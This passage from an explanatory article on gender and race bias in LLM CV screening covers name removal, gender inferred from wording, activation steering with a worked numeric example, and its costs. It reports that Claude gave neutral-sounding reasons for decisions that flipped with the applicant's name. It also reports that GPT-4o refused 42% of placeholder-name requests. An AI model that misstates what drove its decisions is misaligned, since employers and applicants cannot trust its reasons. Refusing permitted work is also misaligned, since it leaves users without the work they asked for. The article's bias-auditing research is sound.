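The details increased the preference for women in six of the seven models, while Gemma 2's preference stayed close to zero. GPT-4o already had a noticeable gap with the simple prompt. The models also favoured Black applicants, usually by more than they favoured women. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had thought might be causing them.

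Telling the models to interview only the top 10% of applicants had a similar effect. When the models wrote brief reasons before deciding, the limit raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average gender gap from 1 point to 7.8 points. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of the women and 6.3% of the men.

The extra details may have exposed an existing preference instead of creating one. Mistral accepted about 87% of applicants with the simple prompt but only 40% with the details about Meta. If a woman's name always multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.35, a model that accepted 90% of the men would accept 92.4% of the women, a gap of 2.4 points. A model that accepted 50% of the men would accept 57.4% of the women, a gap of 7.4 points. The preference is equally strong in both cases, but it changes more decisions in the second because more applicants are close to the borderline. An audit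 should therefore use an acceptance rate close to the employer's real one.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasons for decisions in the conditions with significant gaps. Karvonen and Marks also found none in Claude Sonnet 4's longer reasoning about 63 CVs for which changing the applicant's name and pronouns changed the decision. In one pair, Claude accepted Tamika Williams, saying the skills from her government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, whose CV was otherwise identical, giving as one reason that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

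### Removing names

An employer can also delete names and pronouns before the model reads a CV. In the Japanese experiment, this reduced the effect of a female name from 0.139 points to 0.004. Apart from random variation, this result was guaranteed, because the male and female versions became identical once the names were gone. It shows that the software found the names, but not that real CVs contain no other signs of gender. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

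Real applicants differ in more than their names. A CV may mention a women's college, a career break for childcare or ten years in a job that few men do. Tan and colleagues found that models could infer gender from stereotypical hobbies and activities in CVs without names. Several weak clues can also combine into strong evidence. Suppose that 80% of people with an applicant's career history are women, which makes the odds 4 to 1. If the applicant also has a hobby and a writing style that are each twice as common among women, and the clues are independent, the odds become 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1. A reader could then be 94% sure that the applicant is a woman, compared with 80% from the career history alone.

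The wording of a CV can reveal gender even when nobody chose it to do so. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had five models write German CVs from 30 real but anonymous applicant profiles, each combined with 40 names. The researchers then removed the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by replacing *Beraterin* (female consultant) with *Berater*. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies still correctly identified whether a CV had been written for a man or a woman in 83% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for Qwen 3 8B.

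The best clue to an applicant's gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a skilled worker or specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini preferred the gendered alternative. The researchers had merged its masculine and feminine forms, *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, but *Fachkraft* remained a separate word, so its use still suggested that the applicant was a woman.

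A classifier's ability to detect gender doesn't prove that a screening model would act on it, and Leininger and colleagues did not test hiring decisions. But in experiments by Keita and colleagues, masculine wording alone raised salary estimates by 1.0% to 2.9%, and removing names would not prevent that.

Removing more information makes applicants harder to judge, because employers also need their career history. Wording that hints at gender is easier to fix. In the German experiment, the name in the prompt was the only indication of gender, so applicants who use a chatbot to write a CV can avoid such wording by leaving their name out of the prompt and adding it afterwards. This doesn't help with CVs that applicants write themselves.

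### How to neutralise a gender direction

Karvonen and Marks tried to make the model itself less sensitive to gender, no matter how a CV reveals it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. Activations for texts about men tend to differ in a consistent way from those for texts about women, and researchers can describe this difference as a direction. The method finds this direction and moves every activation to a neutral point along it. The example here has only two numbers per activation, and all its values are invented.

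1. Run the model on texts about men and texts about women, and average the activations for each group. Suppose the averages are (0, 2) for men and (6, 6) for women.
2. Subtract the men's average from the women's, which gives (6, 4). Divide each number by its usual variation (its standard deviation), here 2 and 1, to get (3, 4). Then scale the result to length 1, which gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).
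3. Find where each average lies along this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The men's average is at 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the women's is at 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.4. The midpoint is 5.
4. When the model reads a CV, move each activation v to the midpoint:

new v = v − (position of v along u − 5) × u

Suppose a CV under a woman's name produces the activation (7, 6). Its position along the gender direction is 9, which is 4 above the midpoint of 5, so the method subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (4.6, 2.8). The same CV under a man's name produces (1, 2), at position 2.2, so the method adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (2.68, 4.24). Both activations are now at position 5.

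The woman's and the man's versions are still not identical, although the distance between them has fallen from 7.2 to 2.4. If a later layer used the sum of the two numbers, the gap between the versions would fall from 10 to about 0.5. But if it used the first number minus the second, the gap would grow from 2 to about 3.4. The versions still differ because step 2 divides by the usual variation, which tilts the direction away from the plain difference between the averages. Even without this tilt, individual CVs would differ from the average. Neutralising one direction can therefore reduce the overall effect of gender, but it may not reduce the effect in every decision.

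Karvonen and Marks applied the change at every layer and to every token, for both race and gender. They found the directions using invented decision scenarios but tested them on the real CVs, a fairly demanding test of whether the method generalises. With the details about Meta, the change reduced Mistral's average gender gap from 6.8 to 2.4 points. In another test, with details about General Motors and a demand for exceptional candidates, it reduced the four models' average gaps from between 1.6 and 3.5 points to about 1 point or less.

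Some failures don't show in the averages. With one instruction, for example, Gemma 3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Each figure comes from 222 pairs of applications, so 5.4 points is a net difference of 12 applications, and chance may explain part of the increase.

The method also worked when the CV only hinted at race. When CVs had no names, Mistral favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college over those from two mostly white universities, by an average of 7.6 points. After the change, it favoured the applicants from the mostly white universities by about 1 point. Karvonen and Marks did not run this test for gender, so it is unknown whether the method would work as well when a CV hints at gender through a women's college or a typically female career.

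### The cost to other abilities

The method reduced general ability only slightly in three of the four models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. An earlier version, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

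The change had a larger effect on how many applicants the models accepted. With the details about Meta, Gemma 3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain Gemma's result. Its acceptance rate rose from about 52% to 67% for men and from about 55% to 67% for women, so the change made the model more lenient as well as more even-handed. An employer would have to readjust the selection criteria and then repeat the gender swap test.

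Applying the method requires access to the model's internal activations. Employers who use GPT-4o or Claude over the internet don't have this access, so they would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

### Changes to decisions and changes to wording

Some remedies change the decision, while others may change only the text around it. Asking a model for reasons adds text and may also change the decision, but not reliably toward equal treatment. A model instructed to be fair can still give impartial reasons for a biased decision, as in Claude's decisions about Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Removing names changes decisions because it eliminates any effect the names had. Changing the model internally also affects decisions directly, and it can address the effect of clues that remain in the CV.

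*Acmite* (2026) presents another method for reducing gender bias in models and illustrates it with two equally qualified job candidates. The original model chooses between them by inventing a difference in creativity and analytical ability based on their gender. The treated model suggests further job-related criteria and doesn't link them to either candidate's gender. This is clearly a better answer, but better wording doesn't guarantee a fairer decision, and one example can't show whether the treated model would choose men and women equally often.

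A remedy should also work regardless of which gender the model favours. Unlike an instruction to favour women, moving activations to a midpoint is not designed to favour either gender. But Karvonen and Marks tested it only on interviews for IT jobs, where the models favoured women, and not on salaries or on occupations where models favour men.

Later studies support some of their findings. The Japanese experiment confirms that newer models can favour women despite being told explicitly to ignore gender. Using real job postings, Gao and colleagues found that most newer models also favoured women, but usually by a smaller margin. Neither study tested the internal change. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan had earlier tried to erase information about race from two small models, which removed about half of the bias but worked poorly on prompts in a different format. An employer who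 changed the prompt after a successful test would therefore need to test the model again.
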